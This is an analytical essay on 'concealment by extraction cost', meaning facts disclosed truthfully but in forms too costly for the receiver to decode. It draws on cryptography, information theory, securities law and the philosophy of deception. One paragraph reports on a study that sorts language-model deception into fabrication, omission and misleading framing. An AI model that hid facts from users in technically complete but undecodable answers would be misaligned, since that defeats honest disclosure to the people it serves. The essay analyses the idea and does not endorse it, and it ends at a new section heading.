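# Concealment by extraction cost: when a disclosed truth is too costly to decode

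## Hiding a fact without lying or leaving it out

Concealment by extraction cost means disclosing a fact in a form that takes more computation, time or effort to decode than the audience has available. The disclosure is true and complete, but the people who receive it don't find the fact, although a reader with unlimited patience would. Cryptographers work with the extreme case, an encrypted message that an outsider can copy but not read. Economists encounter this kind of concealment in securities too complex for any buyer to price, and machine-learning researchers encounter it when they study how much a program with limited running time can learn from data.

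An obvious advantage of defining concealment by extraction cost is that people can estimate that cost, or at least bound it, without guessing at anyone's motives. But many honest documents are also hard to decode. A tax code or a mathematical proof may be hard because its subject is hard. The main difficulty is whether such a definition can distinguish deliberate obfuscation from complexity that no honest speaker could have removed. Below, the sender is the party that discloses, and the receiver is the party that must work out what the disclosure says.

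### Four ways to keep someone from knowing

A child who has eaten a whole cake can try to hide it from his parents in four ways. He can lie and say he never touched it. He can say nothing. He can mislead them by saying he had dessert, which is true but suggests he ate only one slice. Justice Sonia Sotomayor used the silent child and the dessert to explain a US Supreme Court ruling, according to SCOTUSblog, a news site that covers the Court. The fourth way, which she had no reason to discuss, is to give his parents a complete and accurate log of every gram of flour, sugar, butter and leftovers that entered or left the kitchen that month. They could work out from the log that a cake is missing, but it would take an evening of calculation, and they don't have the time.

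Philosophers have standard terms for most of these cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as telling another person something one believes is false, intending that person to believe it. By this definition, silence is not a lie, and neither is the remark about dessert. Philosophers call that remark a palter, which is a truthful statement made to mislead. The kitchen log contains no falsehood, omits nothing, and need not hint at anything untrue.

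That is awkward for any rule based only on whether a statement was true and complete. An example is the ruling Sotomayor was explaining, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024). Macquarie owned terminals that stored a fuel oil with a sulphur content near 3%, and its offering documents did not discuss a coming international cap of 0.5% on sulphur in ships' fuel. When the company announced a fall in storage contracts, its shares dropped 41% and an investor sued. The Court held unanimously that Rule 10b–5(b) covers false statements and half-truths but not pure omissions. A plaintiff must identify a statement and show that leaving out a fact made it misleading.

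A plaintiff who faces an undecodable disclosure can show neither a lie nor an omission. The rule can only make a company disclose more information, and a company that has already disclosed everything has none left to add. A lawyer might try to base an argument on the word "clear", because the syllabus, a summary that the Court's reporter prepares, describes the rule as requiring whatever information makes existing statements "clear and complete". But even that wording only requires more information.

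*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly sorts the ways a language model can deceive into fabrication, omission and "pragmatic distortion", meaning true statements that mislead through framing or implication. Of the 50 existing benchmarks it coded, all tested fabrication, nine tested omission, and three touched on distortion. The scheme has no separate category for an answer that is true and complete but takes too much work to decode, though omission or distortion could perhaps be stretched to cover it, depending on what the user ended up believing.

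### One bit, four presentations

In a smaller example, a seller knows whether a product is safe and the buyer does not. The answer, Y, is either "safe" or "unsafe", and the buyer initially considers the two equally likely. The seller has promised to disclose Y and does so. The seller can choose only the presentation, which is the form in which Y appears.

The seller can write a plain sentence: "This product is unsafe." The seller can encrypt that sentence and hand over the ciphertext along with the public key, with which anyone can encrypt but nobody can easily decrypt. Another option is to scatter premises through a long contract. Schedule D names the supplier, page 140 gives the alloy that this supplier uses, a note in the appendix gives the temperature below which the alloy turns brittle, and page 12 gives a working temperature well under it. No clause mentions safety, yet together they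 settle it. (For a safe product the number in the appendix would be different.)

The last presentation is a large graph, a set of points with lines between some of them. The seller draws the lines at random. If the product is unsafe, the seller also adds lines within one small group of points to form a cluster denser than chance would produce. The buyer knows that such a cluster means the product is unsafe.

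The graph comes from finance. In *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, Arora, Barak and colleagues (2011) considered a bank that sells thousands of securities, each built from a pool of assets such as mortgages. Some classes of asset are "lemons" that will always default, and only the bank knows which. The graph has asset classes on one side and securities on the other, with a line wherever a security contains an asset from a class. It is public because the composition of every pool is disclosed. A dishonest bank puts extra lemons into a chosen subset of the securities, just enough to make default more likely, and this creates a dense cluster in the graph.

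How much does each of the seller's presentations tell the buyer? The standard answer comes from Claude Shannon's information theory. Entropy, written H(Y), measures uncertainty as the average of log₂(1/p) over the possible outcomes, where p is an outcome's probability. For even odds it is exactly 1 bit. If the buyer had been 90% sure of safety it would be about 0.47 bits, and for a certainty it is zero. Mutual information is the drop in entropy that comes from seeing the disclosure X:

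I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

The plain sentence leaves no uncertainty about Y, so H(Y|X) = 0 and the sentence carries 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The ciphertext also carries 1 bit, because under a given public key it decrypts to only one message. The contract does too, because its premises entail Y. The graph falls short of 1 bit by a vanishing amount, because there is a vanishingly small chance that a random graph contains a dense cluster by accident. By Shannon's measure, the four presentations are therefore almost equally informative.

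The seller must use the same presentation whether or not the product is safe, since otherwise the choice of form would reveal the answer. The cipher must mix in fresh randomness, or the buyer could encrypt both possible sentences and see which one matches. It also must not be a one-time pad, which scrambles the message with a secret random key of the same length, because the ciphertext would then carry no information about Y and the seller would have withheld the fact.

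Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* that intercepted messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans even if nobody can read them. By the data processing inequality, no computation on the messages can raise that mutual information. Decrypting them therefore adds nothing on this measure, even though nobody can understand them until they are decrypted. Measures other than Shannon's share this limitation. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) lists Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that prints a given string) and Fisher information among the measures that presuppose an observer with unlimited computing power.

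### What a real receiver can do with them

Real buyers have limited time and computing power, perhaps an hour, or a month and some rented computers. Computer scientists describe such limits by how the work grows with the length of the input. A procedure runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of that length, and computer scientists conventionally count such procedures as feasible. For an input of length 100, a cubic procedure takes a million steps, while one whose steps double with every added symbol takes about 10³⁰, or about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

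A sender can use this method because some problems are easy to pose but prohibitively hard to solve. Arora and colleagues illustrate this with factoring. Anyone can multiply 7019 by 5683 to get 39,888,977, but recovering the two primes from the product takes more work, and the gap widens quickly as the numbers get longer. A thousand-digit product fits in a paragraph, and as far as anyone knows, no ordinary computer could factor it in any plausible time. Multiplying large primes is the usual candidate for a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard for efficient procedures to invert on typical outputs.

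"Hard" here means that every polynomial-time procedure succeeds with only negligible probability. A probability is negligible if, as the problem size k grows, it eventually drops below 1/k, 1/k², 1/k¹⁰⁰ and every other positive power of 1/k. For example, 2⁻ᵏ is negligible but 1/k¹⁰ is not. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, though modern cryptography relies on the assumption that they do.

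With limits like these in place, the seller's four presentations come apart.

| Presentation | Shannon information about Y | Buyer with an hour | Buyer with experts, computers and a month | Receiver with no limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sentence | 1 bit | knows Y | knows Y | knows Y |
| Long contract | 1 bit | mostly guessing | knows Y | knows Y |
| Ciphertext | 1 bit | guessing | guessing | knows Y |
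| Large graph | 1 bit, almost exactly | guessing | guessing | knows Y |

The entries for the ciphertext and the graph depend on conjectures. For the graph, Arora and colleagues assume that no efficient procedure can detect a planted dense cluster of suitable size, which is a less standard assumption than the ones behind everyday encryption.

The columns of the table stand for different computational budgets, meaning the computation, time or effort a receiver has available. The extraction cost of Y is the least of these a receiver must use to get Y out of a given presentation. A receiver class is the set of decoding or prediction procedures that a kind of receiver can carry out. Xu and colleagues built a measure of information around such a class, and plain text can be informative on their measure when the matching ciphertext provides roughly no information.

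The gap between receivers can be very large. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed of k bits into a much longer string of n bits that passes for random. Its output has only k bits of Shannon entropy, since the seed determines the whole string. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) proved in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that for observers limited to polynomial time, the same output has nearly n bits of unpredictability, short by about two bits and a negligible term. They reasonably conclude that information is "observer dependent".

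The contract fits this picture less neatly. Decoding it would take perhaps a week of an engineer's and a lawyer's time, which no cryptographer would call hard. Yet a buyer with only an hour is in much the same position as with the cipher. The distinction between polynomial and exponential growth is useful for designing ciphers, but most of the documents people complain about are far too easy to decode to count as hard under it. Finzi and colleagues note that cryptographers have also built schemes on much smaller gaps, such as one that works only against receivers limited to quadratic time.

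A drafter can make a contract as hard to decode as any cipher. Arora and colleagues imagine a derivative whose text includes a 10,000-digit number. It pays out only if next January's unemployment rate, rounded, is the last digit of one of the number's factors. A seller with modest skills can write this contract and estimate its yield, but even the best-equipped investment bank would have no idea what to pay for it.

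### Concealment and deception

A buyer who receives the ciphertext still thinks the odds are even, as she did before. The fact is concealed from her because she gains no knowledge of it, but she is not deceived, since she believes nothing false. The traditional definition of deception in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires the deceiver to intentionally cause a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false.

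The long contract can either leave a buyer ignorant or deceive her. One buyer gives up at page 30 and still thinks the product is as likely to be safe as unsafe. Another skims to the end, sees no warning, and concludes that such a thorough seller would have mentioned any danger. If the product is unsafe, her belief is false, and if the seller was counting on that reaction, the seller has deceived her.

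Some philosophers would call both cases deception. Chisholm and Feehan argued in 1977 that one can deceive "negatively" by stopping someone from acquiring a true belief, such as by hiding a section of the newspaper so that someone else won't read about a distant earthquake. James Mahon has argued that this only keeps the reader ignorant, which is different from giving them a false belief, just as not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from believing that it is Riga.

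Mahon's usage is more convenient here because it distinguishes two things that the seller's example easily separates. But even on the wider definition, the seller has a reply. Hiding the newspaper takes away something the reader would otherwise have had. The ciphertext left the buyer no worse informed than silence would have, though a plain sentence would have told her the fact. Whether the seller prevented her from knowing therefore depends on which alternative the ciphertext is compared with.

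Concealment also does damage when no one holds a false belief. The economist George Akerlof showed this with used cars, in an example that Arora and colleagues retell. A working car is worth $1,000, one car in five is a worthless lemon, and buyers cannot tell which, so they offer the average value, $800. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, and soon only lemons remain, even though the buyers' beliefs were accurate throughout. In the securities market, an efficient pricing method must likewise overvalue the rigged product or undervalue the honest one.

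### Cost, budget and fault

Defining this kind of concealment requires a way to measure how much work decoding takes. The natural starting point is to count the steps needed to reach a full answer, but this misses useful partial progress. A buyer who reads half the contract, for example, may raise their chance of guessing the hidden fact from 50% to 70%. A measure could instead fix the amount of work the receiver can do and track how much their best guess improves.

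Whether a disclosed fact is hidden also depends on the receiver's budget, meaning the resources they have for extracting it. Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell (2018), in *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation*, argue that economists should distinguish a buyer who lacks access to information from one for whom obtaining it is computationally hard. Their example is Volkswagen's diesel engines, which ran cleaner under official test conditions than on most roads. Buyers and regulators had the cars, so in Shannon's sense they had the information, but they couldn't test endless driving conditions. The example is imperfect, since an engine that changes its behaviour during a test also sends a false signal, and many buyers were deceived. Still, a driver could not have found the excess emissions alone, whereas an agency that changed its test could have. A standard of honesty therefore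 needs a reference budget, which it assumes regardless of what a particular receiver has.

The hardest question is what makes the sender to blame for a disclosure that is hard to decode. An honest bank that pools its assets at random also produces a huge graph that buyers cannot check. The conjecture is that buyers cannot tell this graph from a rigged one. For some parameter choices, they cannot prove tampering even after the securities have failed. Because the honest graph is as hard to check as the rigged one, difficulty alone cannot show which bank cheated.

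A more promising test is whether the sender could have presented the same content in a form that was easier to decode. On this approach, choosing the harder form is obfuscation, while honest complexity is the difficulty that would remain in any available presentation. The seller of the unsafe product clearly fails the test, because a plain sentence would have disclosed the danger. The bank is a more difficult case, because no one has a simple way to prove that a graph contains no dense cluster. However, Arora and colleagues found that, in their simplified setting, a bank could design its derivatives to be tamperproof, which would mean that even an honest bank had a better form available than the one it used.

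## Encrypted true statements

A seller who gives buyers an encrypted true statement has disclosed the truth, but at an extraction cost too high for any buyer. This is the limiting case of concealment by extraction cost, and it has the most exact theory because cryptographers have had to define what it means for a reader to learn nothing from a text.

### Perfect secrecy and public-key encryption

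Claude Shannon gave the strictest definition of secrecy in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). A cipher has perfect secrecy if intercepting the ciphertext doesn't change the probability that the interceptor assigns to any possible message. The one-time pad achieves this. Suppose a seller writes "unsafe" as 1 and "safe" as 0, then tosses a coin to get a secret key of 0 or 1. The seller publishes 0 if the message and key match and 1 if they differ. A buyer who sees a 1 knows that either the product is unsafe and the key was 0, or it is safe and the key was 1. Her odds are the same as before, and no amount of computing will change them. This protection requires a fresh key for every message.

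In public-key encryption, by contrast, the ciphertext determines the message. Goldwasser and Micali (1984), in *Probabilistic Encryption*, built a scheme from arithmetic modulo n, which keeps only the remainder after division by n. In a toy version, the seller picks two secret primes, 7 and 11, and publishes their product, 77, together with 6, a number that is not the remainder of any square. To encrypt "safe", the seller squares a random number and keeps the remainder, so 10 becomes 100 and then 23. To encrypt "unsafe", the seller also multiplies that remainder by 6 and reduces the result the same way, so 23 becomes 138 and then 61.

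Anyone who knows the primes can decrypt the messages. The scheme excludes multiples of 7, and all other squares leave a remainder of 1, 2 or 4 when divided by 7. 23 leaves 2, so it encrypts "safe", while 61 leaves 5, so it encrypts "unsafe". Each message has 15 possible ciphertexts, and no number is on both lists. With a modulus of 77, a buyer could write out both lists in a few minutes. With primes hundreds of digits long, the lists would not fit in any computer, and nobody knows an efficient way to tell the two kinds of number apart without the primes.

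### What an efficient reader can learn

Goldwasser and Micali showed that such a cipher must meet a stronger standard than preventing anyone from recovering the whole message. One candidate for a one-way function raises a fixed number g to the power x, modulo a prime. Recovering x appears to be hard, but a quick test shows whether x is even or odd. If the seller recorded the product's safety in the last binary digit of x, a buyer could read it without finding x. Extraction cost therefore has to be measured for a particular fact, since a reader may be able to extract the fact that matters even when most of the document stays hidden.

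The stronger standard uses computational indistinguishability. Let S be a random encryption of "safe" and U a random encryption of "unsafe", both made with keys of size k. Let D be any polynomial-time test that outputs 1 or 0. The test's advantage is

|Pr[D(S) = 1] − Pr[D(U) = 1]|

A test that ignores its input has an advantage of 0, and one that always recognises the message has an advantage of 1. The two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if every such test has a negligible advantage.

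Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, explain indistinguishability through a judge who receives samples from one of two sources and must decide which source produced them. If the two distributions are equal, the judge can only guess, however many samples and however much time he has. This is true of encryptions under the one-time pad with a fresh key each time. With public-key encryption, two different messages have no possible ciphertexts in common, so a judge with unlimited time could identify the source from a single sample. He fails only if both his time and his number of samples are limited.

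Goldwasser and Micali also defined what it means for a ciphertext to reveal nothing about its message, a property now known as semantic security. They compared two guessing games. In the first, an adversary guesses some feature of a randomly chosen message without seeing the message or its ciphertext, so her best strategy is to name the most likely value. In the second, she picks the feature herself and sees the ciphertext before guessing. The cipher is semantically secure if she does at most negligibly better in the second game. For example, a buyer who was already 90% sure the product was safe can guess "safe" and be right 90% of the time, and seeing the ciphertext will not noticeably improve on that.

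The definition makes one exception, for message length. Goldreich notes in *Foundations of Cryptography* that a ciphertext must reveal something about how long the message is. A seller who encrypted "safe" or "unsafe" letter by letter would have to pad the shorter word, because otherwise the length of the ciphertext would give the answer away.

Goldreich states semantic security in terms of simulation. For every efficient procedure that uses the ciphertext, there must be another efficient procedure that does almost as well with only the message's length and whatever the reader already knew. Suppose a buyer has a program for analysing the seller's ciphertext. She could do almost as well by using the public key to encrypt a dummy message of the same length and running the program on that instead. If the program did noticeably better on the seller's ciphertext, it could be used to distinguish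 encryptions of different messages, which the cipher's indistinguishability rules out.

### Knowledge as what the receiver could not compute alone

In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) extended this reasoning from ciphers to communication in general. They argued that a message conveys knowledge only if it gives the result of a computation that the receiver could not feasibly have done alone. A hundred random bits contain a hundred bits of Shannon information but no knowledge, because the receiver could have generated random bits herself by tossing coins.

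They gave the example of a reporter who wonders whether to phone a police officer about a crime. If he could sit at his typewriter and produce the same conversations he would have with the officer, he needn't call. They also defined how to measure the knowledge a sender communicates. It is at most f bits if some efficient program can imitate the conversation so well that every efficient test has an advantage of at most 1 − 1/2ᶠ at telling the two apart, up to a negligible amount. If the tests had an advantage of at most 3/4 against the reporter's imitations, he would get at most two bits from the officer.

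The same measure of knowledge applies to the seller's presentations. A buyer can imitate the plain sentence by tossing a coin and writing "safe" or "unsafe". She matches the seller half the time, so a test that distinguishes her sentence from the seller's can have an advantage of 1/2, and the seller's sentence conveys at most one bit of knowledge. She can imitate the ciphertext almost perfectly by making one herself, so the ciphertext conveys no knowledge, although both presentations carry a full bit by Shannon's measure.

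This account was designed for zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone of a claim without revealing anything else. Suppose a prover wants to show that 6 is not a square modulo 77 without revealing the factors of 77. The verifier tosses a coin in private. For heads she sends a random square multiplied by 6, and for tails she sends a random square. The prover, who can tell them apart, reports how the coin fell. If 6 were a square, the two kinds of number would look alike, and the prover would get 20 tosses right only about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers the verifier is convinced, but she has heard only the results of her own coin tosses, so she could have written the whole transcript herself.

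This simple version works only if the verifier is honest. A dishonest verifier could send a number of her own choosing and learn whether it is a square, which she may have been unable to compute herself. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore constructed a more elaborate protocol that prevents this. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson later showed in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that if secure encryption exists, every claim with a short and easily checked proof also has a zero-knowledge proof.

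In logicians' standard model of knowledge, by contrast, the buyer counts as knowing that the product is unsafe. In that model, a person knows whatever is true in every possible world compatible with what she has observed. The buyer has observed the number 61, and the product is unsafe in every world where the seller sent 61 under this public key. Pucella (2013), in *Knowledge and Security*, considers this model a poor fit for cryptography and describes how to repair it by substituting a blank token for every message the person has no key for. He also distinguishes having received a message from explicitly knowing it. The buyer has received the word "unsafe", in the sense that the ciphertext she holds contains it, but she does not know it.

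### Is an undecodable truth a disclosure?

These definitions support an argument that the seller has not disclosed the fact at all:

1. To disclose a fact to someone is to give her something from which she can learn the fact, or at least estimate it better than before.
2. The buyer can carry out only efficient procedures.
3. Whatever an efficient procedure can work out about the fact from the ciphertext, another can work out almost as well without it.
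4. Therefore the ciphertext does not disclose the fact to the buyer.

Premise 2 is hard to dispute, and premise 3 is semantic security, which holds if the relevant conjectures are true. Premise 1 is the most open to challenge. Someone might object that disclosing a fact only means making it available, as a company does when it files its accounts in a public registry, even if nobody looks. But the accounts are available because anyone who opened the file would learn what is in it, whereas someone who opened the ciphertext would not learn what it encrypts.

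Ciphertext does not disclose a fact merely by logically determining it, even if the seller insists that it does. If it did, publishing a public key would also disclose the secret key, because the public key determines the secret key just as 77 determines its factors, 7 and 11. Nobody who uses encryption, including the seller, could accept that.

I would limit the conclusion to a particular receiver, though, because the same ciphertext discloses the fact to anyone with the key.

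It also makes encrypting the fact equivalent to staying silent about it, and silence is not always wrong. Even if a court treated an encrypted fact as an omitted one, the rule at issue in *Macquarie* would not cover a pure omission. The argument also does not cover the long contract, where Premise 3 is false because a buyer with a month and some experts can learn from the contract what she could not have learned without it.

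### Leaked keys and visible ciphers

One objection is that a ciphertext may become readable if the key leaks, computers improve, or someone finds a faster way to factor large numbers. Unlike silence, publishing a ciphertext leaves something that can be decoded later, perhaps suddenly. A sender can even plan for this by setting a puzzle that takes roughly a chosen amount of work to solve.

This differs from silence, but it doesn't help a buyer who has to decide today. A claim about extraction cost therefore needs to specify a date and what the receiver holds. A buyer with a leaked key is in effect a different receiver. The ciphertext may still be useful to her later as evidence, because 61 can only decrypt to "unsafe" under that key. A one-time pad would not provide such evidence, because a seller who had published a 1 could produce a key of 0 or 1 and claim to have sent either message.

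A second objection is that nobody has deceived the buyer, because she can see that the text is encrypted. That is correct, and she can also ask for a plain answer or refuse to buy. But the argument above concerned disclosure, and letting her see that the text is encrypted does not disclose the fact it contains.

A reader may also not know that there is a message to decode. Shannon listed "concealment systems", such as invisible ink, which hide a message's existence. The long contract is somewhat similar, since a buyer may not realise that its scattered clauses have a combined meaning.

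### Legitimate hiding

The most serious objection is that people encrypt things for good reasons. A patient who encrypts an email to a doctor has no duty to make it readable to an eavesdropper, and no one would call this obfuscation. In some cases, hiding information even makes a disclosure more trustworthy.

*Bayesian Persuasion and Cryptography* (Azar, 2026) gives an example from banking. In models of Bayesian persuasion, a sender commits in advance to a rule, possibly a random one, that turns facts into signals, and then releases whatever signal the rule produces. A regulator might want such a rule for stress tests, because complete secrecy protects weak banks and complete openness can start a run. Suppose 70% of banks are strong, and the regulator announces that strong banks will always pass and weak ones will pass half the time. Out of 100 banks, 70 strong and 15 weak ones pass, so a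 pass raises depositors' confidence that a bank is strong from 70% to about 82%.

The regulator may see a weak bank draw a "fail" and decide not to publish it. Every published result would still come from the rule, but depositors would see only a favourable selection. If the regulator could secretly draw again, every bank would eventually pass, so depositors could learn nothing from a pass.

Azar's solution hides the draw from the regulator. The regulator learns the bank's condition, while the depositors receive the signal and a certificate that the rule produced it. The parties do this without a trusted middleman by using secure two-party computation, in which they jointly run a calculation and each learns only the output meant for it.

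Azar proved that nothing weaker than oblivious transfer is enough to build the protocol. The proof uses random oblivious transfer, in which a sender holds two random strings and a receiver gets one of them, without the sender learning which. If the bank's "condition" is a pair of random strings and the "signal" is one of them chosen at random, any protocol that hides the signal from the sender performs random oblivious transfer. Cryptographers already knew that oblivious transfer is enough to build secure two-party computation, which is enough to build Azar's protocol.

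The guarantee has limits. In the version that allows refusals to take part, a regulator can back out after learning the bank's condition, but the refusal is public and cannot depend on the draw. The protocol also cannot establish that the bank's balance sheet is accurate, so auditors still have to check it.

*Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2026) considers a sender who wants to keep the rule itself secret. A posted price may reveal a trade secret, because a buyer who knows how the seller estimated demand can work out the seller's costs from it. A trusted go-between could keep the price hidden but might leak it, as Goethe's lawyer did when he told the publisher the secret reserve price Goethe had set for a poem.

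Their protocol replaces the lawyer with zero-knowledge proofs. The seller first sends a message that fixes the rule without revealing it, along with a proof that the rule has the properties the seller claims, such as giving buyers no reason to misstate what they would pay. The buyer then reports her valuation, and the seller announces the outcome with a proof that it follows from the fixed rule. The rule is never published, but a seller who departs from it will almost certainly fail the buyer's check.

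In both of these protocols, the receivers know in advance what will stay hidden, and they can check that the sender has kept to the agreement. The seller of the unsafe product, by contrast, hides what they promised to disclose. Even if the seller attached a zero-knowledge proof that the ciphertext contains the true result of a safety test, the buyer would be certain that the true result was there but still not know what it was. This case differs from the patient's email in what the sender owed the reader, which extraction cost alone does not capture.

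### Conjectures and sufficiently large keys

Nobody has proved that any public-key cipher is secure. The ciphertext determines the message, so a reader with unlimited time can always find it by search. A proof of security would therefore have to show that no faster method exists. Such a proof would also settle the open question of whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve.

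Goldwasser and Micali instead proved a conditional result, that anyone who could break their cipher could also efficiently tell squares from non-squares. They pointed out in 1984 that theorists could not yet prove even modest lower bounds on the difficulty of such problems. In 2026, Finzi and colleagues still described pseudorandom generators as conjectural. Azar's protocol can rest on any of several assumptions, including some about lattices that are meant to withstand quantum computers, but all are unproved.

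The definitions are also asymptotic: they describe what happens as keys grow without limit. Goldreich's version requires the reader's advantage to be tiny only for "all sufficiently large n". A cipher could satisfy it even if anyone could instantly break the cipher whenever the key had fewer than a million digits. An attack that took k¹⁰⁰ steps would count as efficient, so the cipher would count as broken, even though the attack would need 10²⁰⁰ steps at k = 100.

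The definitions are even harder to apply to a single document. If the document states whether a product is safe, a program that only prints "safe" and one that only prints "unsafe" both run instantly, and one of them is right. Cryptographers avoid this problem by asking how well a procedure does over many randomly chosen keys and messages. A definition of concealment for a single document would need something similar.

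Canetti and colleagues deal with the problem of size by stating their guarantees in concrete terms. They compare these guarantees to the lock icon in a web browser, which people take to mean that nobody else can read the page. Strictly, it means that nobody else can read the page provided that certain problems are hard, the eavesdropper has no more computing power than, say, all the world's computers combined, and she doesn't make an extraordinarily lucky guess. Their guarantees likewise specify how much computing power an adversary has and how far above one half her chance of guessing correctly can rise. The same two numbers can describe a buyer who has one hour to read a long contract, although her chance of guessing correctly may rise a good deal further.

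## Measuring how much a disclosure tells a given class of receivers

Semantic security describes receivers who learn essentially nothing. A lay buyer with an hour to read the long contract learns something, though less than an engineer would, so ordinary documents need a scale that includes partial learning. Xu and colleagues provide one, V-information, which measures how much a disclosure improves the best prediction that a given class of receivers (V) can make.

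### A prediction game

The definition starts from a game in which the receiver gives a probability to each possible answer, here "safe" and "unsafe", and then learns the truth. Her penalty, called log loss, is −log₂ of the probability she gave to the true answer. She loses 0.152 bits if she gave it 90%, 1 bit if she gave it 50%, and 3.32 bits if she gave it 10%. If she gave it 0%, her loss is infinite.

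She plays after seeing either the disclosure X or nothing, which Xu and colleagues write as ∅. A prediction procedure f takes one of these inputs and returns a probability for each answer, so f[x](y) is the probability it gives to answer y after input x. The receiver class V is a set of such procedures.

Xu and colleagues call this set a predictive family and require it to satisfy a condition called "optional ignorance". If any procedure in V can return a distribution P, V must also contain a procedure that returns P for every input, including no input. A receiver can therefore always disregard the document and make the prediction she would have made without it.

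The V-entropy of Y is the lowest average loss the class can reach without the document, and the conditional V-entropy is the lowest it can reach with it:

H_V(Y) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[∅](Y)]

H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[X](Y)]

Here E is the average over all cases, and "inf" is the lowest value that procedures in V can attain or approach. V-information is the difference between the two:

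I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

V-information equals Shannon's mutual information if V contains every possible procedure. If V contains only procedures that fit straight lines to data, with normally distributed errors of a fixed size, V-information equals the variance of Y multiplied by R², the share of variance that a linear regression explains.

V-information is zero if X and Y are independent. Optional ignorance ensures that it is never negative, because someone who has the document can still make the best prediction possible without it.

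Real receivers can't always ignore what they are given. In *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a small language model on coding tasks from the ContextBench benchmark. With only its own limited view, the model chose both the right item to work on and the right kind of action 63.3% of the time. With the full context added, its accuracy fell to 29.4%. When a larger model read that context and sent a short message instead, accuracy rose to 77.5%. But on a set of tool-use tasks, short messages cut the same small model's accuracy from 88.9% to 65.3%.

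The entropies are also monotonic. If class U contains every procedure in class V, then H_U(Y) ≤ H_V(Y) and H_U(Y|X) ≤ H_V(Y|X), because the best procedure in a larger set is at least as good as the best in a smaller one. V-information is not monotonic, because it is the difference between these two entropies, which can fall by different amounts.

### Why computation can add usable information

The data processing inequality, I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y) for any function t, does not always hold for V-information. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with RSA, a widely used public-key cipher. Let X be a text encrypted with RSA, let t be decryption, and let V be a class of language-processing procedures, which can read ordinary text but cannot break ciphers. Then

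I_V(t(X)→Y) > I_V(X→Y) ≈ 0

The inequality fails because V limits only the prediction step, and the decryption happens outside V. If V already contained every procedure that decrypts the text and then reads it, decrypting the text first would not improve the predictions V allows. A sender can therefore reduce the receiver's work by decrypting, sorting or summarising before disclosing, or add to it by encrypting.

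Mutual information is also symmetric, meaning that X provides as much information about Y as Y does about X, but V-information can be asymmetric. Suppose h is a one-way function, as multiplying large primes seems to be, and V contains every polynomial-time procedure. Then I_V(X→h(X)) is far larger than I_V(h(X)→X).

Usable information can also decline gradually, without a cipher. Xu and colleagues took videos of two handwritten digits that moved by fixed rules, so every pair of frames had the same mutual information. They measured how well a neural network could predict one frame from another. The network got more V-information from nearby frames than from distant ones, and the researchers could use this difference to recover the order of frames fewer than nine steps apart.

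Xie and colleagues proved that a disclosure can be short and leave out nothing relevant, yet still be almost useless to some receivers. However small a fraction of the original's entropy the summary is allowed, there is a task, a summary within that limit that keeps everything relevant, and a class of receivers that makes no errors with the original but does almost no better than a coin toss with the summary. The proof shows only that such cases exist, and it relies on a class that cannot freely convert one form of text into another, as is true of most human readers.

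### The gap between two classes

The usable-information gap is the V-information that a disclosure gives one receiver class minus what it gives another:

gap = I_A(X→Y) − I_B(X→Y)

Suppose again that the product is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, so each class starts with 1 bit of entropy. After reading the plain sentence, both experts and lay readers can assign 100% probability to the right answer. Their loss falls to zero, so each class gains 1 bit and the gap is zero.

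Now suppose that experts always decode the long contract, while lay readers with an hour get it right 90% of the time and cannot tell which of their readings are wrong. A lay reader can do no better than put 90% on whatever answer she reached. Her average loss is

0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits

so the contract gives her class 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. It gives the experts 1 bit, and the gap is 0.469.

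| Presentation | More capable class | Less capable class | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sentence | Experts: 1 bit | Lay readers: 1 bit | 0 |
| Long contract | Experts: 1 bit | Lay readers: 0.531 bits | 0.469 |
| Ciphertext | Key holder: 1 bit | Everyone else: about 0 | about 1 |

The 0.531 bits depend on whether readers know when they have failed to decode the contract, as well as on their 90% success rate. Other lay readers might decode it fully 80% of the time and know when they have failed. If they guess in the remaining cases and are right in half of them, they are also right 90% of the time. But they lose 1 bit only when they fail, an average of 0.2 bits, so the contract gives them 0.8 bits rather than 0.531.

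The ciphertext's value of zero depends on how one defines the class. Suppose the seller uses the same key for every sale, and V is the set of all fast programs. One of those programs has the secret key written into it. No buyer knows which one, but the formula uses the best procedure in the class, so it would assign the ciphertext a value of 1 bit for every buyer. For the value to be zero, the seller must generate a new key pair for each sale, and X must include the public key.

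The key holder then runs the same procedures as everyone else but has an extra input. Conditional V-information deals with this case. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) use it in *Data Checklist* to find out what a text adds to something the receiver already has, which can be called B:

I_V(X→Y|B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,X)

If B is the secret key, the ciphertext adds 1 bit. Without B it adds about 0.

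A sender can also conceal a fact from one class of receivers while another class of similar ability can still extract it. Xu and colleagues examined methods for altering data so that a chosen class of neural networks could no longer predict a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender. On three standard datasets, the methods worked against the chosen class, but other classes of network usually extracted more about the attribute. Anyone who claims that a disclosure conceals a fact should therefore name the class and ideally test a few similar ones.

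### Replacing log loss with what the receiver stands to gain

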